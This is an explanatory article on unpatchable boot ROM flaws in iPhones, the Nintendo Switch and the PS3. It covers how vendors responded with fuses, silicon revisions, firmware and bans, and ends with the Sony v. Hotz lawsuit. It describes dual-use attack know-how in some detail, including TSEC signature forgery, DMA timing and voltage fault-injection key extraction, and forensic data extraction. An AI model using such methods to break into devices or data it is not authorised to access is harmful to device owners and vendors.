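Phones with the A12 went on sale a year before checkm8 came out, so Apple didn't add this lock in response to that exploit. Trail of Bits notes that Apple had considered the threat of another boot ROM exploit when it designed the Secure Enclave.

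Older phones later received a similar protection through an update. Elcomsoft's *Forensically Sound checkm8 Based Extraction of iPhone 5s, 6, 6s and SE* reports that Apple hardened the Secure Enclave's protection on the iPhone 7 through the iPhone X, the newest phones that checkm8 works on. *checkm8 Extraction of iPhone 8, 8 Plus and iPhone X* (Afonin, 2022), a guide for users of Elcomsoft's software, shows the effect. On these three models, an examiner who knew the passcode could extract the data through iOS 13. With iOS 14 or 15, the examiner has to start the phone normally and remove the passcode before running the exploit. Apple couldn't repair the main boot ROM on these phones, but it could still update the software that controls the release of the keys.

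### What forensic tools extract

Elcomsoft was selling a tool based on checkm8 within three months of the exploit's release. Katalov (2019), in *BFU Extraction*, used the tool on an iPhone X that held about 150 GB of data and could reach 45 GB without the passcode. An examiner without the passcode can get the list of installed apps, many photos and other media files, known Wi-Fi networks, a large number of location points, and notifications, which may contain parts of chats.

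The tool also recovered part of the keychain, where iOS keeps passwords and login tokens. iOS leaves some entries readable before the first unlock because the phone needs them to start up properly, and these can include credentials for email accounts. The other saved passwords and the keys for Signal and WhatsApp messages stay encrypted. The method also works on a phone disabled by ten wrong passcodes, unless the owner had set it to erase itself after ten failed attempts.

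Nearly a third of the data is a lot to get from a locked phone, but most of what examiners want is probably in the rest. Afonin warns that they can get very little without the passcode. How much they get depends largely on which protection classes app developers chose, so an app that stores private data in class D leaves it unprotected against this kind of attack.

With the passcode, an examiner can copy the whole file system. The first tools relied on the checkra1n jailbreak, which altered files on the phone. By 2022, Elcomsoft's software instead loaded a modified copy of Apple's firmware into the phone's memory and opened the owner's data read-only. The exploit disappears at a restart, which helps the examiner because the evidence stays unchanged and someone else can repeat the extraction. The software copied about 150 GB an hour.

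Elcomsoft's *iOS Forensic Toolkit 8.0 Now Official* lists support for 76 Apple devices, but what the software can extract depends largely on whether the device has a Secure Enclave. According to B2B Cyber Security's *iOS Extraction Toolkit 8 to extract iPhone and iPad*, the software can find the passcode on older 32-bit devices, which have no Secure Enclave. On 64-bit devices with an unknown passcode, it can perform only a limited BFU (before first unlock) extraction.

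checkm8 doesn't work on the iPhone 11, so examiners needed another way into that model. In a chart of their options, Dubois (2023) showed no way to copy the full file system of an iPhone 11 or later without the passcode. Even with the passcode, they needed a version of iOS with a known bug. usbliter8 removes the dependence on the iOS version for the iPhone XS, XR and 11, but it doesn't supply the passcode.

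In July 2026 Elcomsoft wrote that it was working to add usbliter8 to its forensic software. It had already added the capabilities its checkm8 tools relied on to the A12 version of the exploit, but it did not report extracting any user data. The lock on passcode keys after DFU mode is likely to be an obstacle.

The debugging interface that usbliter8 can switch on doesn't seem to help an attacker read the owner's data either. Trail of Bits, citing a 2016 Apple presentation, explains that opening a phone for debugging forces the Secure Enclave to change its UID key. The owner's existing files then become impossible to decrypt.

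### Returning an altered phone to its owner

An attacker who can't guess the passcode can try to get the owner to type it in. They run the exploit, start an altered version of iOS and put the phone back where they found it. If the owner unlocks the phone, the altered software can record the passcode and read the files.

An attacker who loads altered software and waits for the owner to enter the passcode needs the phone to stay on until then. The software also has to send out what it finds, unless the attacker can get hold of the phone again. On the A12, the lock on passcode keys should stop the phone from opening its files after a start through DFU. The owner would notice that the correct passcode doesn't work, but a fake lock screen could already have recorded it.

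Trail of Bits wrote that nobody can tell directly whether someone has used checkm8 on a phone; they can only look for side effects. If a phone has been out of its owner's hands, the simplest precaution is to restart it before typing the passcode, though this doesn't help if the attacker also used a second bug to make the changes survive a restart.

### From the main processor to the Secure Enclave

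SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones* reported Apple's June 2026 statement that the usbliter8 exploit doesn't bypass data protection and can't be used to directly access files, photos or messages. Apple also said it had fixed the vulnerability in newer devices years earlier. Paradigm Shift agreed that month that the exploit leaves the Secure Enclave itself untouched, but warned that it "opens up wider attack vectors to compromise the Secure Enclave".

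The two statements are compatible because Apple was describing what the exploit does alone, while Paradigm Shift was warning about what someone could add to it. The warning is reasonable because the main processor helps start the Secure Enclave. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, iBoot, which runs on the main processor, assigns the Secure Enclave a region of memory. The main processor then sends the Secure Enclave its operating system, and the Enclave's boot ROM checks that system's signature before running it. An attacker who controls the main processor this early can send false data at each of these points, which an ordinary app can't do.

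Xu Hao of Team Pangu, a Chinese group of iPhone hackers, presented a flaw in the Secure Enclave at a Shanghai conference on July 24, 2020, according to AppleInsider's *Security Enclave vulnerability seems scary, but won't affect most iPhone users*. The team considered the flaw unpatchable.

littlelailo (2020), in *Prove that I had blackbird :)*, traced the flaw to the Secure Enclave's boot ROM. Because the main processor sets up the protected memory, the boot ROM has to verify that the setup is correct, and this check was faulty. Without a working check, the main processor could write into memory that the Secure Enclave's operating system uses, and might take control of it that way.

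According to The iPhone Wiki's *blackbird Exploit*, the exploit for this Secure Enclave flaw works on the A8, A9 and A10 and on the T2, a security chip in some Intel Macs. It requires control of the main processor's boot process, through checkm8 or a bug in iBoot. Before checkm8, the flaw would have been much harder to use.

On a Mac, the T2 chip encrypts the internal storage. It is based on the iPhone 7's A10, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Mac may be vulnerable to hackers, and it can't be patched* (2020), and has the same two flaws. Hackers added T2 support to checkra1n in September 2020. According to Niels Hofmans, a Belgian security consultant who writes as ironPeak, the T2 normally stops with a fatal error if it receives a decryption request in DFU mode. The Secure Enclave exploit bypasses this check, so an attacker with both exploits can undo a protection that checkm8 alone leaves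 in place.

ITPro's *Apple's T2 security chip has an "unpatchable" vulnerability* placed the checkm8 bug in the T2's operating system, which Apple could have updated, but the bug is in the boot ROM.

Even with both exploits, the attacker can't automatically read the files of a Mac owner who uses FileVault, Apple's disk encryption, because the key still depends on the password. But the Secure Enclave enforces the delays between password guesses, so an attacker running their own code there could probably skip them. The owner's protection would then depend on how strong the password is and how long each guess takes to compute.

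A second root of trust limits the damage when the first fails, provided it doesn't rely on the first. On most phones vulnerable to checkm8, Apple's second boot ROM kept most of the data encrypted. On the A8, A9 and A10, however, the second boot ROM was vulnerable because it accepted a memory setup from the main processor without checking it properly. Similarly, the PS3's isolated processor exposed its keys after trusting a length supplied by the main processor. Designers of a second root of trust should assume that the main processor will send it hostile data.

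The Secure Enclave, a separate processor, can withhold the owner's keys, but it doesn't stop the main processor from running unsigned software. The same design would be less useful to a console maker, whose main concern is usually which games the machine runs.

### A separate chip to count the guesses

From the A13 onward, Apple's chips include a component called the Boot Monitor, which Apple designed to work even if the Secure Enclave's boot ROM has a bug. It computes a hash of the operating system that the Secure Enclave loads, and certain keys depend on this hash, so altered software gets different keys.

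A related feature, Apple's Sealed Key Protection (SKP), ties keys to measurements of other software on the device. On a Mac with Apple's own processor, the main boot ROM makes some of these measurements. An attacker who controlled that ROM might be able to falsify them, so this part of the protection depends more on the boot ROM than the Boot Monitor does.

Apple also moved the counting of passcode attempts to another chip. The Secure Enclave keeps part of its key material in separate storage. Through the A11, this was a simple memory chip with no security features. The A12 came with a secure storage chip, and devices first released in autumn 2020 or later have a second version that counts the attempts itself.

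This version of the storage chip holds what Apple calls a counter lockbox. For each attempt, the Secure Enclave combines the passcode with the UID and sends the result to the chip. The chip adds one to its counter before it checks the result, so an attacker can't keep a wrong guess from being counted by cutting the power after it. If the result is correct, the chip releases a value needed to decrypt the files and resets the counter. If the attempts exceed the limit (ten on an iPhone), the chip erases the lockbox, and the files become permanently unreadable.

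Someone who took over the Secure Enclave of such a phone could therefore make only ten guesses at the passcode, unless they also broke the storage chip. The iPhones that usbliter8 works on came out too early to have this version of the chip. If someone finds a way to use usbliter8 to break into the Secure Enclave on those iPhones, a short numeric passcode may not protect the owner's data for long.

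## What could vendors still change in sold devices and in new ones?

NVIDIA and Nintendo could correct the Switch's boot ROM bug only in consoles that had not yet left the factory. For consoles already sold, Nintendo released an update in November 2018 that moved a crucial part of the boot process to a second processor inside the same chip. Hackers got around this within about three weeks, and in February 2019 two of them broke the second processor's ROM, which no update can repair either.

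Vendors can block access to some chip flaws with an update, because attackers can reach them only through software the vendor still controls. The Switch had some flaws of this kind, and Nintendo's updates worked better against them than against the console's other chip flaws.

### Corrections stored in fuses

The Tegra X1 has a way to correct its boot ROM without a silicon revision. As Switchbrew's *Fuse registers* describes it, the boot ROM reads a set of patch fuses and uses them to set up a small piece of hardware that can change what the boot processor receives when it reads the ROM:

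1. The factory burns a list of patches into the fuses. Each patch is 32 bits long. Half of it gives a position in the boot ROM, and the other half is a replacement for the 16 bits at that position.
2. When the chip starts, the boot ROM loads this list into the patch hardware.
3. If the processor reads from a listed position, the patch hardware returns the replacement. Everywhere else, the processor gets the original contents of the ROM.

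Sixteen bits are enough for one short instruction. For a longer correction, the replacement is a call instruction that sends the processor to a routine also stored in the fuses. The early Switches had twelve patches and about 330 bytes of such routines. Some patches adjusted clocks or USB settings, and others corrected mistakes in the boot ROM.

One of these patches prevents an oversized copy. When the Switch wakes from sleep, its boot ROM copies a program back from main memory, and the original code didn't check that the program would fit. The patch halts the chip if the program is 131,072 bytes or larger. NVIDIA had therefore used fuses to fix one missing length check in this boot ROM but overlooked the one in the USB code.

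The fix for the USB bug, which newer consoles have, is a single patch. The length field of a USB query consists of two bytes, so

length = 256 × upper byte + lower byte.

The patch always sets the upper byte of the length to zero, which lowers the maximum length from 65,535 to 255. The USB buffers hold at least 4,096 bytes, so the copy can no longer overrun them and reach the stack. The faulty code is still there, and the chip presumably still returns up to 255 bytes when it should return two, but an attacker can't take control that way.

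### Why sold consoles could not get the patch

Although the repair takes only 32 bits, Temkin proposed no solution for consoles already sold. During production the manufacturer burns a "production" fuse, after which the hardware blocks writes to the patch fuses. According to Switchbrew, only a group of fuses reserved for the device maker remains writable. Nintendo's boot loader burns some of those to keep owners from going back to older firmware.

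Leaving the patch fuses writable would have been dangerous, even though they were the only means of repair. A patch changes what the boot ROM does at every start, and nobody can undo it. An attacker who briefly gained control of a console could have used the fuses to turn off the signature check permanently or make the console unusable.

Nintendo couldn't have relied on its software to block such writes instead. The chip has a setting that disables all fuse writing until the next restart, but before firmware 3.0.0, Nintendo's first boot loader failed to turn it on when the console started normally. Switchbrew didn't consider this a big problem, because the production fuse had already locked everything except the reserved group.

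### Patched consoles and a revised chip

Corrected Switch consoles were on sale by mid-2018. TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* cites a forum user's figure of nearly 20 million older consoles left vulnerable. Shaikh's *New Nintendo Switch Units Can't Be Exploited via the "Fusée Gelée" Hack* puts the number at well over 15 million. Updating the older consoles to firmware 5 does not protect them, because the USB attack works before any firmware loads, so TechRadar was wrong to say that updated consoles were safe.

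Switchbrew's *Fuses* distinguishes two batches of patched consoles by a revision number in their fuses. In the second batch, the USB fix replaced an older patch that had kept the boot ROM from failing while it waited for a signal from a USB port. This suggests the fuses had little room for more patches.

Consoles with the USB fix reportedly came with firmware 4.1, which was still vulnerable to another exploit, called Déjà vu. But Déjà vu depended on Nintendo's software, so Nintendo could fix it with an update.

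The next step was a silicon revision, which hackers call Mariko. Nintendo used it in a new version of the console with the model number HAC-001-01. Switchbrew credits the revised chip with fixing the USB bug and several others:

- The boot ROM checks the memory settings that it restores after sleep, which attackers could previously use to write anywhere in memory.
- The encryption hardware saves its state in protected memory during sleep, where the main processor can't read or alter it.
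- The graphics processor can no longer bypass the limits on which memory it may use.

The revised chip also stores its boot keys encrypted in the fuses and requires an encrypted boot loader. These changes go well beyond fixing the USB bug, and work on them probably began before the exploit came out. The April 24, 2018, version of Switchbrew's *Fuses*, from the day after Temkin's release, notes that firmware 5.0.0 already had a setting to tell the new chip from the old one.

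The new chip needed patches too. According to a later version of Switchbrew's page, the chip's boot ROM passes the wrong arguments to the function that blocks reading of the encryption keys. A patch disables this function entirely, which is acceptable only because the new hardware already blocks such reading when it starts. A replacement boot ROM contains new code that nobody can change later, so the maker needs patch fuses for it as well.

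### Moving the boot process to another processor

On consoles Nintendo had already sold, attackers could still control the boot processor before Nintendo's software ran, and they had the chip's keys. In *Full key extraction of NVIDIA™ TSEC*, plutooo recalls extracting the main key with another hacker, Derrek, in 2017, through the boot ROM's code for waking from sleep.

The Tegra X1 also contains a security processor called the TSEC, which normally handles copy protection for video sent to a television. It has its own memory, its own ROM and its own secrets, and it runs a program with full privileges only if the program has a valid signature from NVIDIA. Nintendo had used it since the console's launch to compute one of the boot keys. With firmware 6.2.0, released in November 2018, the TSEC took over a much larger part of the boot process:

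1. The boot ROM and Nintendo's first boot loader run on the boot processor as before.
2. The boot loader gives the TSEC a program, and the TSEC's ROM checks its signature.
3. The program checks that the rest of the chip is in the expected state, then halts the boot processor.
4. It decrypts the next boot loader with keys that only the TSEC can compute.
5. It restarts the boot processor at the beginning of the decrypted boot loader.

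Nothing an attacker had left running on the boot processor would survive the restart. An attacker who skipped the TSEC would have an encrypted boot loader and no key for it, while one who used the TSEC would lose control to Nintendo's code. plutooo thought this would have been the greatest comeback in the history of console security if the TSEC had been sound.

Hackers who stayed on older firmware could not use Nintendo's online shop, which required version 6.2.0, according to Neowin's *Nintendo's solution to Switch bootROM hardware exploit has been cracked* (2018).

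### The first defeat, in November 2018

hexkyz and SciresM (2021), in *Je Ne Sais Quoi*, tell how hackers got past the new design. They first ran Nintendo's TSEC program under their own control, but it noticed that the console hadn't started in the normal way and stopped. They then looked at which parts of the chip it was trying to read.

The TSEC checked the chip's state by reading its registers, small storage locations that hold settings, through the memory system. The hackers controlled the rest of the chip, including the unit that translates memory addresses, and used that unit to redirect the TSEC's requests to copies of the registers that they had filled with the expected values. The checks passed, so the program decrypted the boot loader and wrote the keys to ordinary memory that the hackers could read, instead of to protected hardware.

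On November 23, 2018, the hacker motezazer announced that 6.2.0 had been cracked. As proof, motezazer published hashes of the decrypted boot loader and the new master key, which show that someone has the originals without revealing them. 6.2.0 came out that month, so it was cracked at most 22 days after its release.

Nintendo's plan was weak because attackers controlled the chip before the TSEC program started, so they might have prepared anything the program could examine. The Secure Enclave flaw on some iPhones had a similar cause.

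### Old signed programs that stayed valid

Nintendo fixed this weakness a couple of months later in firmware 7.0.0, which made the TSEC bypass the address translation and perform many more checks. By then the hackers could already run their own code on the TSEC.

The attack exploited an older program that NVIDIA had signed for the Switch. The program copied data to its stack using a length from an unverified table, so an attacker could make the copy overwrite a return address. Attackers had already exploited the same kind of mistake in the Switch's boot ROM and the PS3's isolated loaders.

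Nintendo could write a better program, but vbe0201's *How Not to Provide Secure Access to a Secret* explains that an attacker could always bring back the faulty one and get the same keys from it, because the TSEC has no way to revoke a signature. Repairs were also awkward because the keys that a program computes depend on its signature, so changing the code that generates a key would have changed the key.

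From this foothold the hackers learned to sign their own programs. The TSEC's ROM computes a fingerprint of a program and then calculates

signing key = AES(secret, seed)

signature = AES(signing key, fingerprint).

Here AES(*a*, *b*) means *b* encrypted with the key *a*. The secret is built into the chip, and whoever loads the program supplies the seed. NVIDIA's programs always use a seed of zero, but the ROM accepts any value.

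A signed program can also have the TSEC encrypt that program's own signature with one of the chip's secrets. If the hackers take over a program whose signature is *S*, they can obtain AES(secret, *S*), which is the signing key for the seed *S*. They can then sign anything without learning the secret, as long as they supply *S* as the seed.

But the attackers' programs had different signatures, so they couldn't compute the keys that Nintendo's program computed. To get those keys, the attackers had to run their code while Nintendo's signature was still in place. This was possible because the TSEC checks a program's signature before decrypting the program. An attacker can submit Nintendo's program with the wrong encryption setting. The signature is valid, but the TSEC then either decrypts a program that wasn't encrypted or runs an encrypted one without decrypting it. With some luck, the garbled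 code contains an instruction that jumps to code the attacker put in place beforehand.

SciresM writes that they discovered this trick less than 24 hours before Nintendo released 7.0.0. It let them get the new keys without finding a mistake in Nintendo's new program.

### Breaking a ROM that nobody could read

hexkyz and SciresM worried that Nintendo would find a way to block these attacks too, so they went after the TSEC's ROM itself. Nobody had a copy of it. The processor can run the code in this ROM, but no known method lets anyone read it.

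The TSEC's ROM had a flaw that the two hackers could test from outside. The TSEC can move data between memories in the background while it runs other code, and the ROM didn't wait for these transfers to finish. The ROM also kept its stack in memory that other programs could use. The hackers could therefore start thousands of transfers, jump into the ROM, and hope that one transfer copied or overwrote the stack at a useful moment.

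To find out what to overwrite, they needed a map of the ROM. They found a debugging feature that marks an address and clears the mark if the processor runs an instruction there. Trying every address gave them the position and length of each instruction. They could also see some of the encryption commands the ROM issued. From this, they worked out where the ROM compares the computed signature with the one the program supplied. They then used a well-timed transfer to make the ROM jump to that comparison with values they had chosen on both sides.

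This took the two of them 300 to 400 hours of work in February 2019. They could now run any code with any signature value, so they could compute every key that an official program could. They recovered the 6.2.0 keys again, this time directly. Nintendo later released firmware 8.1.0, which fixed all the software flaws they knew of, but the ROM attack still worked and gave them the new keys.

Switchbrew lists no fix for this flaw and describes it as affecting the TSEC in all Tegra devices. The flaw became public in January 2021, almost two years after the two hackers used it. During that time, Nintendo may not have known why its updates were failing.

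Keeping the ROM secret delayed the attackers by a few weeks but protected nothing in the end. According to vbe0201, hackers had mostly ignored the TSEC before 6.2.0 because they could run its program and copy the resulting key. The protections in a chip that few people have studied are hard to judge, and Nintendo gave skilled people a reason to study the TSEC by making it essential.

### A signing key in every chip

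The TSEC also had a design weakness. According to NVIDIA documentation quoted by hexkyz and SciresM, it supports only the AES cipher. The key that checks an AES signature can also make one, so every Tegra X1 had to contain the signing key for TSEC programs.

plutooo got this key out, along with the TSEC's other built-in secrets. A processor like the X1 can change its own supply voltage by sending a message to the power chip. plutooo used the USB exploit to take over the main processor and lowered the voltage until the encryption hardware began to make errors while everything else kept running. A few thousand faulty results were enough to calculate the keys with a known mathematical method.

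This fault injection required no equipment attached to the circuit board. Breaking one root of trust also helped to break another, because plutooo needed control of the main processor to set the voltage. If the TSEC had checked signatures with RSA, an attacker who extracted everything in the chip would still not have had the signing key.

### When an update can close off a flaw in the chip

The Switch's USB bug is unpatchable, but Nintendo could protect the boot ROM from a bug in how it restores memory settings after sleep without changing the ROM itself. To exploit that bug, an attacker must alter certain registers before the console goes to sleep, and Nintendo's software controls access to those registers.

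Nintendo needed several attempts to fix this. In firmware 1.0.0, ordinary programs could reach the registers. Firmware 2.0.0 restricted them to the most privileged software and added checks before sleep. Hackers then found Déjà vu, an attack that uses a part of the chip that moves data to overwrite the program Nintendo runs just before sleep. In 6.0.0, Nintendo began comparing the program in memory with the original, but it forgot to check the addresses that tell the processor where to start and to switch off one of the controllers that could overwrite them. Switchbrew suggests that Nintendo missed this controller because NVIDIA's manual for the X1 barely mentions it. After firmware 8.0.0 blocked the controller, nothing could overwrite those addresses at the right time.

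Nintendo dealt with the flaw in the Switch's graphics processor in the same way. The graphics processor could bypass the chip's general memory protection and read or change almost any data. From firmware 5.0.0 on, Nintendo put its system programs' memory in areas that the graphics processor couldn't reach. The flaw remained in the hardware until the silicon revision, but attackers could no longer use it to take over system programs.

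An update can block access to a flaw in the chip if attackers can reach the flaw only through the vendor's updatable software and can't restore an older version of that software. The sleep bug met both conditions on a fully updated console with the USB fix. The USB bug fails the first condition because the boot ROM responds to USB queries before any of Nintendo's software has loaded. The TSEC's faulty signed program fails the second because the TSEC will always accept old programs.

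These repairs did little to protect consoles with the USB bug, because an attacker can start the chip with their own software and skip Nintendo's checks.

### What Sony could do with updates

Sony also found that an update achieves little if people can reinstall the old version. It had fixed the PS3 kernel bug that the PSJailbreak USB device exploited. But bushing and colleagues explained in their 2010 talk that owners could use another USB device to put the console into a service mode. The console was supposed to accept only Sony's own device, but hackers had extracted the secret key that identified it. A leaked service program then let owners install firmware from before the fix.

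Even after outsiders had the signing keys, Sony could still replace the updatable loaders and give them new verification keys. New games required new firmware, which gave owners a reason to install these changes. Someone who kept old firmware could go on running unauthorised software but could not play the latest games. Chris Jefferson, a reader of Schneier on Security, thought this requirement had severely limited the usefulness of the earlier hacks.

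This pressure works on consoles already sold and needs no special hardware. Its effect grows with time, because a console kept on old firmware misses more games every year. But it works only while the boot chain has at least one layer that Sony can change and outsiders haven't broken. The loss of the signing keys became public in December 2010, and the key to the last updatable layer became public in October 2012, so Sony's updates had some effect for up to 22 months. The period may have been shorter if hackers had the second key well before its release.

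### Waiting for old devices to disappear

If no update can help, the vendor can only sell corrected devices and wait for people to replace the old ones. MITRE notes that owners may have to stop using devices with a flawed root of trust. That may be realistic for industrial controllers, but a recall of the Switch would have made little sense, because the people who wanted to exploit the bug would have kept their consoles.

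Apple was in a better position because its newer phones had neither of its two boot ROM flaws by the time the flaws became public. Phones without the checkm8 flaw had been out for about a year when it was disclosed, and phones without the usbliter8 flaw for much longer. The newest chip affected by usbliter8 was almost seven years old in June 2026. Apple told SecurityWeek that usbliter8 doesn't affect watches with the S6 chip or later, or any Macs.

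Nintendo had no such head start when the Switch exploit came out, but Apple's was partly luck. Nobody had published the flaw in the A12 and A13 while those were Apple's latest chips, though someone could have found it then. Apple also kept selling the iPhone 8 after releasing newer chips without the checkm8 bug, so the number of vulnerable phones kept growing.

Replacement also protects a phone owner better than it protects a console maker. If someone buys a new iPhone, the old flaw no longer endangers their data. But the people Nintendo wants to stop can still buy a used Switch from before mid-2018. Sales of corrected consoles lower the share of vulnerable ones but hardly reduce their number.

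The old consoles also help people study the new ones. Some of the keys that hackers extracted from firmware 6.2.0, 7.0.0 and 8.1.0 are the same on every console with the original chip. With a single vulnerable Switch, hackers could therefore decrypt system software that corrected consoles also ran and look for bugs in it.

### The responses compared

| Response | What the vendor must have built in beforehand | Units it reaches | How long it held |
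|---|---|---|---|
| Patch fuses on the Switch, 2018 | Patch hardware and spare room in the fuses | Only consoles still in production | Permanently, for this one bug |
| Silicon revision of the Switch's chip | Nothing | Only new consoles | Permanently, for the bugs it fixed; the new boot ROM needed patches of its own |
| Moving the boot process to the TSEC, firmware 6.2.0 | A second processor with its own ROM and secrets | Every console with the update | 22 days at most; beyond repair from February 2019 |
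| Closing the route to the sleep bug, firmware 2.0.0 to 8.0.0 | Updatable software between the attacker and the flaw | Updated consoles, but no real help on those with the USB bug | Earlier versions left gaps; 8.0.0 closed the known ones |
| New PS3 firmware after the loss of the signing keys | Loaders that Sony could still replace | Every console with the update | Until October 2012 at the latest |
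| New iPhone chips | Nothing | Only people who buy a newer phone | Permanently for each flaw, but the A12 introduced another |

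## How far did the breaks spread, and did bans and lawsuits limit them?

Finding a flaw in a console can take a few skilled people months. How far the break then spreads depends on how much work other owners must do to use it and how many of them want to. By the end of 2010, there were 73 million Nintendo Wii consoles, and about 1 million people used the main homebrew program for them.

Nintendo and Sony could not repair the broken devices, but they could ban them from their online services, which works even on a console whose boot ROM protection has failed completely. Some sellers of hacking devices faced lawsuits or prosecution, but legal action could not recall code that hackers had already published.

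### What the next user has to do

Nobody who uses a published break has to repeat the work of finding it. What remains for each further device depends on the kind of break:

| Break | What each further device needs | How often |
|---|---|---|
| PS3 signing keys | A file, installed like a system update | Once |
| Switch boot ROM | A piece of wire, a cable and a computer | At every start |
| checkm8 on most iPhones | A cable and a computer | At every start |
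| usbliter8 | A microcontroller board, a cable and a computer | At every start |

The PS3 was the easiest to hack because its owners needed no exploit, as long as their firmware still trusted the lost keys. The Switch took more patience. In 2018, fail0verflow wrote that it had no guide for average users and that they probably shouldn't try its software yet. The group thought an Android phone or a second Switch could replace the computer used to run the exploit.

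The board that Paradigm Shift recommends for usbliter8 has a full-size USB socket, so an ordinary Lightning cable fits. With some other boards, the user has to cut a cable open and solder it on. One board works with any number of phones.

On consoles, sellers did much of the remaining work for buyers. PSJailbreak, the USB device that broke into the PS3's kernel in 2010, had so many imitators that bushing and colleagues joked about "over 9000 clones". The usual product for the Switch is a USB stick that works with software, according to Nintendo's *Circumvention Devices*. Some sellers left buyers nothing to do. Android Authority's *Avast! Nintendo takes aim at Switch pirates on Reddit* (2024) reports that Nintendo asked a court for subpoenas against Reddit, Discord and others to identify people selling modified consoles with pirated games already on them.

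### How many owners took part

bushing and colleagues gave three figures for the Wii in their 2010 talk: 73 million consoles, 30 million with a vulnerable boot loader, and 1 million users of the Homebrew Channel, a program for starting unofficial software. That is about 1.4% of all Wiis. Even if every one of those users had a console with the vulnerable boot loader, they would be only 1 in 30 of the people who did.

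The number is probably reliable, since the group wrote code for the program's online updates and could count the consoles that requested them. But it leaves out people who fitted a chip to the disc drive just to play copied games, so the share of modified Wiis must have been higher than 1.4%. The figures are not enough to work out how much higher.

US prosecutors estimated that Team Xecuter, a group that sold modchips for the Switch, caused more than $65 million in losses. At $60 a game, that would be about 1.1 million lost sales. The estimate can't be converted into a number of modified Switches, because the group also sold devices for other consoles, one owner can copy dozens of games, and many of those copies would never have been sales. It also doesn't cover people who used the free exploits.

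### How Nintendo's servers recognise a console

An owner who controls the boot ROM controls the console, but not the servers it connects to. In 2018 SciresM worked out how a Switch gets permission to play a game online. TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Switch Piracy is “Unstoppable”* summarises the procedure:

1. The console identifies itself with a client certificate, a credential that Nintendo installs at the factory and that is different in every unit.
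2. If Nintendo hasn't banned that certificate, its server sends back a token that lets the console go online.
3. The server checks the owner's Nintendo account.
4. The console asks for another token for the game it wants to run. For a cartridge, it sends data that identifies the cartridge. For a download, it sends a ticket that contains the console's ID and the account that bought the game.

GamesIndustry.biz's *New security measure from Nintendo 'perfectly prevents' digital piracy on the Switch* also quotes SciresM as saying that Nintendo can compare the ID in the ticket with the one in the certificate and ban the console if they differ. Nobody outside Nintendo can forge a ticket, because the secret needed to make one was never in the console.

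Cartridges are a weaker point because someone could copy the identifying data from a genuine one. SciresM thought Nintendo could notice people sharing that data.

These checks only establish whether somebody bought the game. To detect altered software, a server has to rely largely on what the console reports, and a person who took control at the boot ROM can change those reports. An owner who runs unofficial programs but buys their games is therefore probably harder to catch than a pirate.

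Banned owners have tried to get back online. On the Nintendo 3DS, an earlier handheld, hackers could fake a token for a banned console, but Lifehacker Australia reports that this doesn't work on the Switch. *incognito*, a program by blawar, erases identifying data from the console, though according to its notes, users shouldn't rely on it to prevent a ban. A Switch without its certificate can't use Nintendo's network anyway.

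The remaining option is to use a certificate from another console. blawar says one of the tool's two purposes is to protect against programs that steal certificates, and Vice reported that Switch pirates were using malware to take each other's files to download more games. A stolen certificate works only until Nintendo bans it too.

### What a ban takes away

Sony turned to bans soon after it lost control of the PS3's keys. In February 2011, PlayStation Blog's *Official Statement Regarding PS3 Circumvention Devices and Pirated Software* warned owners that using such devices or software would permanently end their access to the PlayStation Network. Sony repeated the threat when another key came out in 2012. The Escapist's *Sony Threatens Permabans for PlayStation 3 Hackers* explains that this key let hackers decrypt changes to the network's security code, which would have made it easier to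 see what Sony was checking.

A ban matters only to people who want the services it blocks, and it can reduce the maker's sales as well as shut out pirates. One reader of the PlayStation Blog wrote in April 2011 that they owned two PS3s, an unmodified one for the network and a modified one that they kept off it. They had bought at least 25 games and more than 300 songs from Sony's store and wanted to use them on both consoles.

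Nintendo's recent bans have been harsher, although the consoles involved had no known boot ROM flaw. In June 2025 Nintendo banned Switch 2 consoles after their owners used a MiG cartridge, which loads game files from a memory card. According to Android Authority, trying to load a game from one could trigger a ban, even if the file was the owner's backup. The bans applied to the console, not the owner's account. BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles* adds that a factory reset didn't lift them.

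A banned Switch 2 still plays games offline. According to Wccftech's *Nintendo Swiftly Wields the Ban Hammer Against Switch 2 Flashcart Users*, it loses access to online matches, chat, the shop, game updates, and Game-Key Cards, which are cartridges that contain permission to download a game instead of the game itself. As more games depend on downloads, a ban will take away more of what the owner paid for. Nintendo can go further under its May 2025 user agreement, which allows it to make a device "permanently unusable in whole or in part" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

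Because a ban applies to the console, it can also punish the wrong person. Buyers of used Switch 2s may not learn of a ban until they try to go online (Nintendo Life, 2025). In September 2026, owners in Asia, Europe and the United States got the message that means a permanent ban, and many said they had only used genuine games. According to GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans*, one owner said customer service had blamed a server fault, and the bans then began to disappear. Nintendo had made no public statement by then. Notebookcheck noted that the owners risked losing access to games they had bought.

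Nintendo couldn't make this sort of mistake on a million consoles overnight through fuses or boot ROMs, but it also couldn't have reversed one there within days. Among the Switch's defences, only server-side control lets Nintendo target individual consoles and later undo what it did.

### Sony against George Hotz

In January 2011 George Hotz, who had published an iPhone boot ROM exploit the year before, posted a PS3 key and software for running unauthorised programs on firmware 3.55. Sony sued him and members of fail0verflow on January 11. Its main claims were under computer intrusion laws and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing copy protection and distributing tools to do so.

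Within seven weeks, the court had issued a restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which made Hotz take down the postings. *Sony, Hotz Settle PS3 Hacking Lawsuit* (Graft, 2011) reports that the court also let Sony impound Hotz's hard drives and demand records from PayPal, Twitter, Google and others.

Sony and Hotz settled on March 31. The U.S. District Court's *Final Judgment Upon Consent and Permanent Injunction* (2011) permanently bars Hotz from circumventing the protection of any Sony product, distributing tools for doing so, or knowingly linking to sites that offer them. Each violation carries a $10,000 penalty. If Hotz distributes something in violation of the order, each download counts separately, up to a cap of $250,000. The judgment ordered no payment for what Hotz had already done, and each side bore its own costs. According to Graft, Sony also dropped its claims against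 the fail0verflow members, and the other settlement terms are confidential.

Hotz denied wrongdoing throughout. Because the case settled, the court never gave a final ruling on whether publishing the keys was illegal, or on Hotz's objection that a California court had no authority over someone in New Jersey.

The lawsuit failed to contain the break. The injunction binds Hotz and people acting with him, and by April the material was on many other sites. Sony's lawyers, Kilpatrick Townsend & Stockton (2011), had demanded that GitHub remove a set of PS3 tools. The Berkeley Technology Law Journal quotes the journalist Ben Kuchera's view that the code "will always be a Google search away" and mentions that a Sony representative had posted the key on Twitter by mistake. The suit also did not prevent the second PS3 leak, which came eighteen months after the settlement.

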